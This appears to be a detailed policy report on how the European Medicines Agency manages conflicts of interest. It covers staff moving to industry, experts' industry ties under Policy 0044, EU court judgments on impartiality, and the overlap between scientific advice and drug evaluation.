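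Marino denied undue sympathy for the industry and said he had worked hard to challenge court decisions that favoured companies over transparency. Rasi, then EMA's director, argued that rejecting experienced managers only because they had worked in industry would be discriminatory, and that in this case the revolving door had worked in EMA's favour. A lawyer who knows how companies protect their data may be the best person to argue against them, but restricting that lawyer's work on one former employer doesn't change an outlook formed over 23 years.

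EMA's management board (2025) kept the same approach in rules that took effect in May 2025. Staff may not work for, advise or own shares in a drug company, and anyone who inherits shares must dispose of them within six months. For three years after leaving a drug company, recruits with scientific or regulatory duties cannot work on any of its medicines. Recruits who led a company's clinical trial cannot work on the medicine they tested, and those from a university or hospital cannot handle that institution's applications. Staff with purely administrative or technical duties face no such restrictions over former employers in the drug industry.

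The rules define a conflict by company, so a recruit can work immediately on a medicine made by a former employer's competitor. The recruit's knowledge of the field may be a reason to hire them, but their old firm could benefit if a competitor's medicine is delayed. EMA guards against this through collective decision-making, annual declarations of interests and checks by managers before they assign tasks. A separate policy covers committee members and outside experts.

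### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of poor administration by EU bodies and can open inquiries on her own initiative. In July 2025 she began examining how 15 EU agencies, including EMA, handled moves to outside jobs between January 2023 and June 2025. Her staff inspected 54 files from nine agencies. According to her *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026), 34 files concerned the plans of former staff, eight outside work during unpaid leave, and 12 former agency board members.

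The agencies refused one of the 34 plans. The person wanted to join a company that had a contract with the agency, and the agency judged that the move could cast doubt on its decisions about that contract. In another case, an agency barred someone from a new post for ten months after they last had access to sensitive information. Other approvals came with restrictions or a reminder of the rules. About half of the 34 plans involved the private sector, and most of the others involved EU bodies, international organisations or national administrations.

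EMA told the inquiry in January 2026 that it had never prohibited a move, according to the Ombudsman's report of the meeting (2026). It said that few staff leave, that most of those who do are retiring, and that most of the plans they declare concern voluntary or academic work and raise no conflict of interest. The one refusal therefore came from another agency, for a reason that resembles the problem with Marino's move to DLA Piper, which EMA allowed. The file on the refusal is confidential, so the two cases may differ in important ways, but they suggest that agencies applying the same article can reach opposite results on similar facts.

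EMA also said it does not proactively monitor former staff. It reminds staff of their duties when they leave, tells the new employers of senior staff about restrictions, and keeps an internal register so that current staff know whom the restrictions cover. If it received a specific warning, it would contact the person and the employer and could open an inquiry. Only four of the 15 agencies had provisions for monitoring compliance. One of them, the European Food Safety Authority, searches online for its former senior staff every year and sends them reminders every six months.

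EMA removes information about restrictions from its website after two years, even though some, such as the ban covering Marino's former cases, are permanent. The restrictions stay on its internal register, but outsiders can no longer check them. EMA told the Ombudsman's inquiry that it was willing to reconsider the two-year limit if data protection rules allowed. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in April 2026 with good-practice guidelines for all the agencies.

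### What a near-zero refusal rate means

An agency can be strict and still refuse only one of 34 plans. Only about 17 of the plans involved the private sector, and some of those may have had nothing to do with the person's former work. Some agencies encourage staff to talk to an ethics team as soon as they start negotiating for a job, and a discouraging answer could end a plan before anyone files a notice. Staff who know the rules may never apply for the jobs most likely to cause trouble. Conditions attached to an approval may also remove most of the risk, particularly when it comes from a single contract or court case.

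Conditions only help if people follow them, though, and an agency that does not monitor its former staff will rarely find out when they don't. EMA's system depends on a current employee, a competitor or a journalist reporting a breach. The initial assessment also depends heavily on what leavers declare. In Lönngren's case, EMA asked for details only after outsiders had raised concerns.

There is better evidence that EU bodies have sometimes been too lenient about such moves. The European Banking Authority, which sets common rules for banks, allowed its executive director to become head of a financial lobby group, subject to restrictions. The Ombudsman found that it should have forbidden the move. According to Union Syndicale's *Ombudsman: move of former EBA director*, she added that if this case did not justify a ban, no move would. Prescrire reported that in 2022, after an inquiry into 100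 moves from EU institutions to the private sector, she also criticised the Commission as too lax. These findings are not about EMA, but they concern the article that EMA applies.

The inquiry also leaves out the staff of the national agencies, who do most of the assessment for EMA but are not subject to the EU Staff Regulations. If an assessor at a national agency joins the company whose medicine they have just assessed, that country's rules apply. EMA's record of never refusing a move therefore does not cover these assessors, and the wider European system could still be unsafe even if few of EMA's own staff moved to industry.

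Judging by the record, an EMA official who hopes for a job in industry can expect to get permission, perhaps with limits on contact for two years. Those limits make a former official less useful to an employer who mainly wants access to EMA, but do little to reduce the value of the person's expertise. The rules therefore leave most of the reward for moving in place, which matters only if the prospect of it influences officials' decisions while they are still at EMA.

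### Do future jobs change regulators' decisions?

The prospect of a job in industry could make regulators softer or tougher. According to one explanation, they become softer because officials do favours for companies that might hire them. Another explanation is that employers pay for expertise, which officials prove by being thorough and demanding. For example, a lawyer who has won difficult cases against companies is worth more to a law firm than one who settled them for small sums.

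The best-known study of medicines regulators does not test either explanation. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two American doctors, traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood disease drugs between 2001 and 2010. They searched staff records, publications and LinkedIn in 2015 and 2016. Mezher (2016) reports in *FDA and the Public Interest* that 27 of the reviewers still worked at the FDA, 15 had gone to work or consult for the drug industry, and eight could not be traced. Most of those who had left and could be traced had therefore gone to industry.

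This shows that a job in industry is a realistic prospect for an FDA cancer-drug reviewer. Bien and Prasad did not examine whether the 15 had been more favourable to their future employers, or more lenient in general, than the reviewers who stayed. Specialisation may partly explain the result, since few employers other than drug companies need someone who can review a cancer trial.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tests whether job prospects affect officials' decisions at the US patent office. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that were likely employers, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors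 later cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality. Favours to likely employers explain this pattern much better than differences in application quality, which could arise if, for example, examiners join firms that work in their own technical field and file strong applications.

Research on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the laws on financial markets, points the other way. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. It measured how aggressive each case was, for instance by the damages recovered and whether the lawyers named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later left for private law firms had pursued cases more aggressively, as the expertise explanation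 predicts. It also found some signs of leniency in narrower groups of cases, so the average does not rule out favours.

The kind of work may explain the difference. A patent examiner handles many applications with considerable discretion, and few people notice when a weak patent gets through. A securities lawyer works on a few public cases, where rival law firms can judge the lawyer's skill directly. Officials probably have the most incentive to be tough when future employers can see their good work, and are probably most tempted to do favours when nobody else would notice bad work.

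Medicines assessment has features of both. EMA publishes its assessment reports and two teams assess every new medicine, so a single assessor has little power to deliver a favourable opinion. An assessor known for finding weaknesses in a trial could also be valuable to a company that wants to avoid them. Yet an assessor can help a company by leaving a question out of a draft, and nobody outside will know unless the other team raises it. Drug companies can also hire the assessor directly, whereas the patent examiners and securities lawyers mostly moved to law firms that represented the companies concerned.

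The case for restrictions depends on which explanation is right. If officials do favours for future employers, a long cooling-off period protects the public by making those favours less rewarding. But if officials show their skill by being tough, the same period removes part of the reward for good work and makes the regulator a less attractive employer. That would be a particular problem for EMA, whose board heard in 2011 that the agency was struggling to recruit scientists on short contracts at lower pay. People on such contracts know from the start that they will need another job.

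Researchers could test the two explanations on European medicines by comparing how assessors treated companies that later hired them with how they treated other companies. EMA's published reports and dissenting votes would provide some of the data. Finding out where the assessors went afterwards would be harder, because EMA's public register covers only its own senior staff.

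## How does the medicines agency handle experts with industry ties?

Outside experts can work for EMA and a drug company at the same time, so rules about waiting between jobs are not enough for them. European law bars EMA's experts from having industry interests that could affect their impartiality, but it also requires EMA to provide the best possible scientific advice. These requirements can conflict because the doctors who know most about a new medicine have often tested it, or one of its competitors, for a company.

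EMA tries to meet both demands through Policy 0044, which it first adopted in 2004. The current version took effect on 1 May 2025 and covers EMA's scientific committees, such as the CHMP, and the working parties and scientific advisory groups that support them. An advisory group brings together specialists in one field, such as neurology, to answer the CHMP's questions about a medicine. Most committee members are long-standing employees of national agencies, so the hardest cases usually arise in the advisory groups.

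### What experts declare

Under Policy 0044, an interest becomes a competing interest only if it may affect the expert's impartiality in a particular task, or if others could reasonably think so. The European Medicines Agency (2024) divides the ties that experts must declare into two classes. Direct interests include shares, patents, personal fees, any job with a drug company, paid or unpaid, and any advice to one, including a lecture at an event it organises. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, a company grant for the expert's work, paid through an employer, and direct interests held by a spouse, registered partner, child or parent. Experts need not declare shares held through a diversified fund that they do not manage, or reasonable travel costs for a conference.

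Experts submit a declaration of interests and a CV before they start work, and EMA publishes both. EMA's system automatically classifies each expert as having direct interests, indirect interests or none. EMA staff then decide what the expert may do, based on the kind of interest, how recent it is and the role they would fill. Staff screen committee nominees this way before EMA formally accepts a nomination.

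The system depends on experts declaring their interests honestly. EMA compares the dates in each new expert's declaration with the CV and examines a sample of declarations every year, according to its replies in *Overview of comments received on the draft revision of EMA's Policy* (2025). These checks can catch mistakes in a declaration, but not a consultancy that the expert left out of both the declaration and the CV. EMA can also investigate experts for breach of trust. Since a revision in December 2025, that procedure has focused on apparent intention and gross negligence, according to EMA's *Handling competing interests*.

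EMA has enforced its rules badly in the past. Prescrire's *Management of conflicts of interest at the EMA* (2025) describes a 2009 European Commission audit, which found that some declarations of interests were incomplete and that some leaders of EMA's product teams had recently worked with the companies whose drugs they were handling. The audit was one reason the European Parliament refused to approve EMA's accounts for 2009 and 2010. EMA tightened the policy in 2012 and relaxed parts of it in 2014.

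### Which roles a tie closes

The table shows the main restrictions on CHMP members with ties to drug companies. "May not assess" means the member takes no part in the discussion, the final deliberation or the vote.

| Tie to a drug company | Member, while the tie lasts | Member, for three years afterwards | Rapporteur, for three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | No role at EMA | May not assess the company's medicines | May not lead on the company's medicines, or on the same condition if the job concerned a particular medicine |
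| Consultant on general matters | No role at EMA | May not assess the company's medicines | May not lead on the company's medicines |
| Consultant on a particular medicine | No committee role | May not assess that medicine | May not lead on any medicine for that condition |
| Trial investigator | May not assess that medicine or others for the same condition | May not assess that medicine | May not lead on any medicine for that condition |
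| Shares or other financial interests | No role at EMA | No restriction | No restriction |
| Close relative with a direct interest | May not assess the company's medicines | No restriction | No restriction |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

Advisory groups follow almost the same rules. The main exception is that a consultant on a particular medicine may join an advisory group but may not take part in discussions of that medicine or others for the same condition. Committee chairs face the strictest limits and may not have been company employees, consultants or trial investigators in the previous three years.

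The cooling-off period applies after jobs, consultancies and trials, but not after investments. An expert who sells shares in a company can assess its medicines the next day. This makes sense if the only worry is that the expert would profit from the decision, since selling the shares prevents that. A former consultant is no longer paid by the company either, but may keep the relationships and outlook that came with the work.

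EMA makes its most generous exception for grants. If a company gives a grant to a committee member's institution for the member's own work, the member cannot be a rapporteur for that company's medicines while the grant lasts, but can discuss and vote on them. If the grant pays the member to help develop a medicine under an agreement with the company, EMA counts it as a direct interest and excludes the member from its committees.

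Members who plan to take a job with a drug company must tell EMA immediately, even if they have not signed a contract. EMA then excludes them from all its activities. This prevents them from doing favours for a future employer, provided they report their plans as soon as they form them.

### Expert witnesses

Sometimes the only people who understand a disease or treatment have ties that would exclude them. EMA can then invite one of them to give written or oral evidence as an expert witness. Expert witnesses may not take part in the committee's discussions, deliberations or conclusions. If they appear in person, they attend the meeting only while the company is present, and the company can also question them.

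This arrangement lets the committee hear what the specialist knows, while people without the tie decide how much weight to give it. The company's presence is also a safeguard, because a witness who has worked for a competitor must make any criticism in front of people who know the data well. However, the committee may not know which questions to ask, and if its members misunderstand the disease during their private discussion, the witness is no longer there to correct them.

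### A clinician who tested a competitor's drug

Suppose a psychiatrist runs one hospital's part of company A's trial of a drug for alcohol dependence, and company B then asks EMA to authorise its own drug for the same condition.

While the trial continues, the psychiatrist has an indirect interest. She can belong to the CHMP or an advisory group, but she may not assess A's drug, B's drug or any other treatment for alcohol dependence. She could still assess a schizophrenia drug, even one made by company A, because the restriction on investigators depends on the condition, not the company. If EMA needs her knowledge of alcohol dependence, it can call her as an expert witness on B's drug.

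For three years after the trial ends, she may not assess A's drug, but she can discuss and vote on B's as an ordinary member. She cannot be a rapporteur for any alcohol dependence drug during that time. The disease-wide exclusion applies only to leading roles, although Prescrire describes the new rule as excluding former investigators from all work on the disease for at least three years.

Company A would benefit from a refusal of B's drug just as much after the trial ends as before, and the psychiatrist may also hope to run A's next trial. EMA treats recurring work for a company as a current interest. That should cover an investigator who regularly runs A's trials, but not one who only hopes to be asked again.

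Before 2025, the policy would have restricted the psychiatrist much less. The 2016 version allowed a trial's principal investigator to join an advisory group's discussion of the drug she was testing, as long as she stayed out of the final deliberation and vote. It limited people with ties to a rival product only if they were chairs or rapporteurs or held other leading roles, and only when there were one or two rivals.

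### The Hopveus judgment

EMA was forced to change these rules by a real case much like the psychiatrist's. In 2018, the French company D & A Pharma applied for authorisation of Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The CHMP gave a negative opinion in October 2019, and the company requested a re-examination. The committee consulted a specially formed group of experts and gave a second negative opinion. The European Commission refused authorisation in July 2020.

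One of the experts was the principal investigator in a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. A second had advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. D & A Pharma argued that these ties made the procedure unfair. The EU's General Court disagreed, holding that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led it, and that nobody had shown any sign of personal bias. It also held that the drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop.

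In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected each part of this reasoning. The right to good administration requires objective impartiality, so an institution must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. An applicant does not have to prove that an expert was actually biased, which would be almost impossible because the experts' deliberations are confidential. Making the decision collectively does not solve the problem, since any member can influence the others during the discussion.

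The judges also held that the General Court should have considered whether the two drugs could replace each other in practice, since a doctor might switch a patient from one to the other as symptoms changed. The company behind AD 04 could have gained a lot from a refusal of Hopveus. EMA has wide discretion to balance independence against expertise, but the need for more experts does not justify insufficient safeguards.

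The Court instead annulled the refusal because the CHMP had formed a special group when D & A Pharma had asked for the established psychiatry advisory group. EMA's own guidelines promised that the CHMP would consult the established group in the relevant field if an applicant made a timely and reasoned request. The judges did not find that either expert had acted unfairly, and they did not consider whether Hopveus worked.

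The Court's test of legitimate doubt is much easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which is appropriate for a rule meant to prevent harm. Every EU institution must also respect the right to impartial treatment, so an AI developer could make the same argument about outside experts whom the AI Office consults.

### Where the Court protected expertise

Nine months earlier, the Court had overturned a lower court's ruling that went too far in the other direction. In 2018 the Commission refused the Spanish company Pharma Mar authorisation for Aplidin, a drug for a cancer of the bone marrow. Two of the experts EMA consulted worked at a university hospital, which controlled a cell therapy centre that met EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. The General Court annulled the refusal because it considered the whole hospital a company on that basis, and its staff company employees.

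Germany and Estonia appealed, and in *Germany and Estonia v Pharma Mar and Commission* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court had erred in law. It sent the case back to the General Court. University hospitals provide care, teaching and research and do not market medicines. Excluding all their staff because of one unit could leave EMA short of specialists, particularly for rare diseases and advanced treatments such as cell therapies.

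EMA now bars people from working for it if their hospital unit makes medicines, or holds or seeks an authorisation. Their colleagues elsewhere in the hospital can work for EMA, but not on applications from their own institution. EMA's *Revision of EMA Policy 0044* (2025) lists the other changes that followed the two judgments. Experts with current ties to a medicine are now also restricted in their work on other medicines for the same condition, and excluded experts must miss the discussion as well as the vote. EMA also aligned the rules for committees and advisory groups.

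Both judgments began with a company whose medicine had been refused. Prescrire complains that EMA did nothing for a decade, then tightened its rules within months once companies started to use experts' interests against the agency. Lawsuits are also likely to expose only some conflicts of interest. A refused applicant has reason to look for an expert who worked for a competitor, but a successful applicant has no reason to complain about an expert who was too friendly to it, which is the kind of conflict that critics of industry influence fear most.

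### The lecanemab meeting

The Hopveus judgment disrupted the assessment of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug from Eisai and Biogen sold as Leqembi. EMA's neurology advisory group had discussed the drug on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. EMA annulled the group's advice because of possible competing interests, according to Pink Sheet's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). Eisai's hearing before the CHMP, planned for 19 March, did not take place, and EMA had to arrange a new expert meeting.

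After the judgment, EMA had little choice but to repeat the meeting. If it had kept the original advice, any company unhappy with the outcome could have challenged the whole procedure. Repeating the meeting delayed a decision that patients were waiting for, but a successful lawsuit could have delayed it for years.

BioArctic, a Swedish company with a stake in lecanemab, also objected to the experts who remained. It told EMA that some of them had publicly supported competing scientific theories and doubted whether the drug deserved approval. Eisai made a similar complaint and asked EMA to treat public statements about a medicine as a source of bias. Eisai said the FDA removes proposed advisers who comment publicly before a meeting.

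EMA refused to exclude people for their opinions, saying that this would not respect freedom of speech and that its groups contain members with different views. The Court had rejected a similar argument about collective decisions in the Hopveus case, but that case involved a commercial tie. EMA needs to hear experts' opinions about theories of Alzheimer's disease, and other members can challenge those opinions openly, which they cannot do with a financial interest they may not know about. Still, a specialist whose reputation depends on one theory may find it as hard to change position as one who has taken a company's money, and Policy 0044 does not address this.

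### Does independence cost expertise?

Almost everyone who commented on the 2025 rules said they wanted experts who were both impartial and knowledgeable, but they disagreed about how often EMA has to choose between the two. The industry association EFPIA supported the general approach but warned that Europe was running short of qualified people. As evidence, it cited a fall in non-commercial clinical trials in the EU from 1,250 in 2018 to 966 in 2023, since the doctors who run trials are often the ones regulators consult. It also noted that excluding experts from all products for a condition could reach much further than the old rule on rival products, because two drugs may treat the same disease without competing for the same patients.

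Medical societies had similar worries. The European Association for Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics argued that experts who do no research are likely to have outdated knowledge. It wanted EMA to treat scientific interests, which bring no personal financial gain, more leniently than financial ones. The European Hematology Association said that some types of haemophilia have fewer than a handful of leading specialists, all of whom inevitably advise drug companies. Yet it also praised the revision as sensible and balanced, which suggests that it considered the problem manageable.

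Many patient groups have few sources of funding besides industry. The European Federation of Allergy and Airways Diseases Patients' Associations pointed out that patients also advise companies so that treatments suit the people who use them. It feared that the rules would exclude its most experienced members. EMA replied that patients who advise a company must accept limits on their work for EMA, which can consult other patients instead.

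Prescrire rejects the idea that good advice conflicts with independence. It argues that EMA has accepted a "myth that competing interests are proof of a person's expertise". A tie is some evidence of knowledge, because companies look for experts who know their field. But companies may also choose experts who are persuasive, well connected or sympathetic, and a doctor who has treated hundreds of patients may never have worked for a company.

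EMA's own figures partly support this argument. In 2021, 781 of the 3,868 experts on its list declared direct or indirect interests, so about 80% declared none. However, many of those without ties are staff of national agencies, and having many independent experts overall does not help if the few specialists in a rare disease all work with industry. Strict rules probably cause problems mainly for such diseases, and expert witnesses are most useful there.

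EMA expects little or no effect on its committees but more difficulty filling advisory groups. It plans to look beyond people who have run trials and recruit more doctors who treat the condition. These doctors can judge whether a benefit matters to patients and whether a side effect is tolerable. They may be less able to spot flaws in how a company ran its trial, but the committee's own assessors and statisticians can catch some of them.

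Eight researchers, including Courtney Davis, thought the rules were still too weak. They asked for a cooling-off period longer than three years for decision-makers, and wanted experts to declare company hospitality and payments that reach them through intermediaries. EMA kept the three-year period, which it called adequate and similar to those of other institutions. It said it would be disproportionate to make experts report indirect funding that did not support their own activities.

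### Do ties change experts' votes?

The main evidence on whether ties influence experts comes from the FDA, whose advisory committees vote on drugs in public. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the financial interests of 1,379 committee members with their votes. It covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016). Members whose only financial ties were to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to both that company and others showed no such bias.

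One possible explanation is that an adviser who works for several competing companies has less reason to favour any one of them. Another is that companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who can risk displeasing a client. The study cannot show that a tie caused any particular vote, since a company may also hire people who already think well of its drug. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, warning that simply counting them would exclude some good advisers along with the bad.

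Other studies have found no effect. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's committee on digestive diseases between 1998 and 2018. Members with a tie to the drug's manufacturer were about as likely to vote for approval as the rest. But only 33 votes came from such members, so the study could not rule out that their odds of voting favourably were anywhere from about half to more than twice those of other members.

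The timing of the studies may help explain their results. According to Khan and colleagues, studies of votes from 2001 to 2004 and from 1997 to 2011 found bias towards the manufacturer, while a study of all committees from 2008 to 2014 and one of cancer drugs from 2000 to 2014 did not. In 2007 Congress limited the waivers that let advisers with conflicts take part. On the digestive diseases committee, the share of votes cast by people with ties fell from 32% in 1996–2000 to 10% in 2016–2020, and nobody with a tie to the manufacturer voted after 2005. Stricter rules may therefore have removed the ties that mattered most, though the later studies may also have been too small to detect a modest bias.

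*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that found these conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because a biased member can cast a biased vote without changing the majority. It does not settle the matter, because a member can also persuade colleagues before the vote, and a count of votes cannot measure that influence. Such influence was the Court's concern in the Hopveus case.

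If Pham-Kanter is right, EMA's rules leave a gap. Policy 0044 does not distinguish between experts who work for one company and those who work for several. A consultant who advises a single company on one medicine can join an advisory group assessing the same company's drug for another condition. A trial investigator can do the same, and can also vote on the CHMP. These experts may have the same kind of exclusive tie that was associated with favourable votes in the United States. EMA could close the gap by extending these experts' restrictions to all the company's medicines, and would lose less expertise than if it excluded them from everything.

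Nobody can easily repeat the American research on EMA's advisory groups, because they deliberate in private. The CHMP's dissents are public but rare.

### Can outsiders check?

EMA publishes its experts' declarations of interests, but outsiders have struggled to examine older ones. In *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency*, Boesen, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis (2024) wanted to know who had written 13 EMA guidelines on trials of psychiatric drugs, which tell companies what evidence EMA expects and so influence many later decisions. They asked for the committee members' declarations in February 2020 and received the first documents in November 2022. EMA's move from London to Amsterdam and the pandemic may have contributed to the delay, and the researchers attributed about four months of it to a job change on their side.

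The documents covered three of the guidelines. Five or six of the roughly 35 CHMP members at the time (14% to 18%) had financial ties to industry. Two of them had ties to companies that had commented on the draft guideline for schizophrenia drugs, and one of the two had worked for Lundbeck on two schizophrenia drugs less than three years earlier. The study does not show that either member influenced the guideline or took part in work on it. The working party that drafted it would have had more opportunity to influence it, but EMA did not send the working party members' declarations. The researchers withdrew their request for documents on the other ten guidelines when EMA warned of further long delays.

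Boesen and colleagues also found that EMA removes declarations from its website a year after the expert signs them, but keeps them internally for 15 years. A guideline or an authorisation can remain in force long after the related declarations are taken down. Keeping old declarations online would cost little and, unlike a longer cooling-off period, would not exclude any experts.

Checks on patient representatives are weaker still in the United States. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022, using records of the representatives' other activities and the donors of the groups they worked with. At 38% of meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation with drug company funding. At 11%, the organisation received money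 from the manufacturer of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these connections at the meeting.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the industry funding affected votes or discussions. They probably undercounted the ties, because they assumed that a group had no industry donors if it published none. Most of these representatives had no personal payments to declare, and the FDA's disclosure form does not explicitly ask about organisations.

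EMA requires patient representatives to declare company grants that support their own activities, but even a declared grant does not stop an ordinary member from discussing and voting on the donor's medicine. A company's general donation to a patient organisation may not have to be declared, so the same search of donor lists in Europe could turn up ties that EMA's declarations do not show.

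## Can a regulator advise a company and then judge its product?

An expert with no industry ties can still have a stake in a medicine if they helped EMA prepare scientific advice on the medicine's trials. EU law requires EMA to give such advice, as its director, Guido Rasi, told the European Ombudsman in the letter *Strategic inquiry into pre-submission activities organised by the European Medicines Agency* (2017). EMA therefore cannot avoid the problem by refusing to advise, but it can decide who advises, who judges the results and how much the public sees.

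### How a company gets advice

A company can ask EMA for advice at any stage of a medicine's development. It sends specific questions with its own proposed answers, for example on whether a trial will last long enough or compares the medicine with the right treatment. EMA does not advise on whether existing results are good enough for authorisation. According to EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, advice concerns how to produce evidence, and only the later assessment weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks.

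The CHMP delegates the drafting to its Scientific Advice Working Party, a group of up to 36 experts. EMA's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) sets out the timetable. The working party appoints two of its members as coordinators, and the company has no say in the choice. Each coordinator forms a team of assessors. The first reports are due after about 20 days, and the working party discusses them ten days later. If the working party sees no need to meet the company, the CHMP adopts the final letter on about day 40. If the working party disagrees with the company's plan, or its members are divided, it can call the company to a meeting, and the letter follows on about day 70. The company never sees the coordinators' reports.

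EMA starts work only after the company has paid the fee. Small companies get a 90% discount, and some academic developers pay nothing.

The advice letter binds neither side. A company can run a different trial, and the CHMP can refuse a medicine whose trial followed the advice exactly. But EMA considers how closely an applicant followed the advice and expects a good justification for any departure. Regnström, who worked in EMA's scientific advice office, told small companies in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017) that the advice reflects the standards the CHMP will later apply.

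Most companies use the service. In 2018 two-thirds of the medicines on which EMA gave an opinion had received advice, on average two or three times during development. EMA started 479 advice procedures in the first half of 2026, up from 385 in the same period of 2025 (Gravanis, 2026, *Updates from EMA on scientific advice*).

### Advisers who became judges

In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into whether these early contacts could influence EMA's opinions, or appear to. Over two years she consulted regulators, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and her staff met EMA twice. She examined the system as a whole rather than any particular medicine, so her findings concern the risk of bias, not proven cases.

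The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) found that EMA already used different staff for advice and evaluation but did not separate its outside experts in the same way. About a fifth of the working party's members also sat on the CHMP. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had been a coordinator for advice on the same medicine, and in one case each year both had.

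Ten percent of the 89 opinions in 2018 is roughly nine medicines. The overlap could only arise where a company had asked for advice, so the rate among those medicines was closer to 15%.

Suppose a coordinator accepts a company's plan to measure whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, rather than whether patients live longer. During the four years of the trial, other research shows that shrinkage is a poor guide to survival in that cancer. If the coordinator is now a rapporteur, she has to tell her colleagues that the trial she endorsed does not answer the most important question. Campaign groups and academics told the Ombudsman that an expert in this position may feel bound by the earlier advice, or fear for her reputation if she reverses it. Her reluctance would benefit the company even if she had taken no money from it and did not like it.

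### EMA's defence

EMA argued that qualified experts are scarce in some fields and that excluding any of them from either advising companies or evaluating medicines could harm public health. Nearly all the national authorities and industry representatives who answered the consultation agreed the safeguards were adequate. They added that using the same experts at both stages makes EMA's view of a medicine more consistent. The national authorities were partly defending their own arrangements, since they nominate experts for both roles.

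The figures support the scarcity argument less strongly than EMA suggested. In about nine evaluations out of ten, EMA appointed two rapporteurs who had not been coordinators. EMA also did not show that scarcity explained the remaining cases. It told the inquiry that an expert's earlier role as coordinator was "not necessarily" a factor when the CHMP appointed rapporteurs, so some overlaps may have arisen because nobody tried to avoid them.

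EMA's other main argument was that committees make the decisions. In the European Ombudsman's *Report on the second meeting with the European Medicines Agency* (2019), EMA said that more than 30 experts review each opinion and that a rapporteur's vote counts the same as anyone else's. It also said the CHMP would reject a medicine that followed outdated advice. O'Reilly accepted that the CHMP sometimes disagrees with its rapporteurs. But coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts for discussion, so they can shape the debate before anyone votes. In the Hopveus case, which concerned commercial ties, the Court of Justice later rejected an argument similar to EMA's.

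O'Reilly concluded that EMA should separate advisers from evaluators "to the greatest extent possible". She suggested that the CHMP consider earlier advisory roles when it appoints rapporteurs, and that at least one rapporteur should have had no prominent role in advising on the medicine. If EMA had to appoint a former adviser, it should publish its reasons. She also wanted it to publish a detailed log of its contacts with the company before the application, including the experts' names.

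### What EMA changed

EMA replied formally in November 2019. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019), it agreed to separate the roles as far as possible and to introduce a log of advice, which it would publish once a medicine was authorised. Pink Sheet, in *EMA Heeds Ombudsman's Advice On Avoiding Perception Of Bias In Drug Evaluations*, expected the changes in early 2020.

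The written rule came much later, in the February 2025 revision of EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025), last revised in 2014. In principle, a rapporteur must not have been a coordinator for the same medicine. The CHMP can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two rapporteurs. EMA may have followed this practice before it wrote the rule down. However, EMA still says in its guidance for companies, updated a month later, that it appoints rapporteurs independently of any earlier role as coordinator, probably because nobody corrected an old passage.

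The rule ensures that at least one of the two rapporteurs did not lead the advice on the trial. It does not apply to the assessors on their teams, who do much of the work. O'Reilly had suggested that EMA publish its reasons for any exception, but the rule does not require this. The CHMP also still adopts both the advice and the opinion, so its members may hesitate to criticise a trial that their own committee recommended.

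EMA also works closely with some companies outside the advice procedure, through its PRIME scheme, which supports promising medicines for conditions with no satisfactory treatment. Under the scheme, EMA appoints a rapporteur years earlier than usual to guide the company towards its application. The agency told the inquiry that this person does not automatically become a coordinator and that the normal safeguards apply. But a rapporteur who has followed a medicine for years may be as reluctant as a former coordinator to find fault with its development. O'Reilly's suggestions for separating the roles covered only scientific advice.

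### Do companies that follow advice do better?

To show that its advice works, EMA told the Ombudsman that 15% of companies that followed the advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. These failures presumably include applications that companies withdrew, since only five of EMA's 89 opinions in 2018 were negative.

The closest published figures come from *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer and colleagues, 2015), which examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. The study checked whether companies had followed the advice on the primary outcome, comparison treatment and statistical method of their main trials. Hofer and colleagues were EMA staff and members of its advice working party, according to The Pharma Letter's *Scientific advice leads to stronger applications from industry, says EMA* (2015), so they were evaluating their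 own service.

| Applications, 2008–2012 | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 168 | 72% |
| No relevant advice | 89 | 62 | 70% |
| Received relevant advice | 143 | 106 | 74% |
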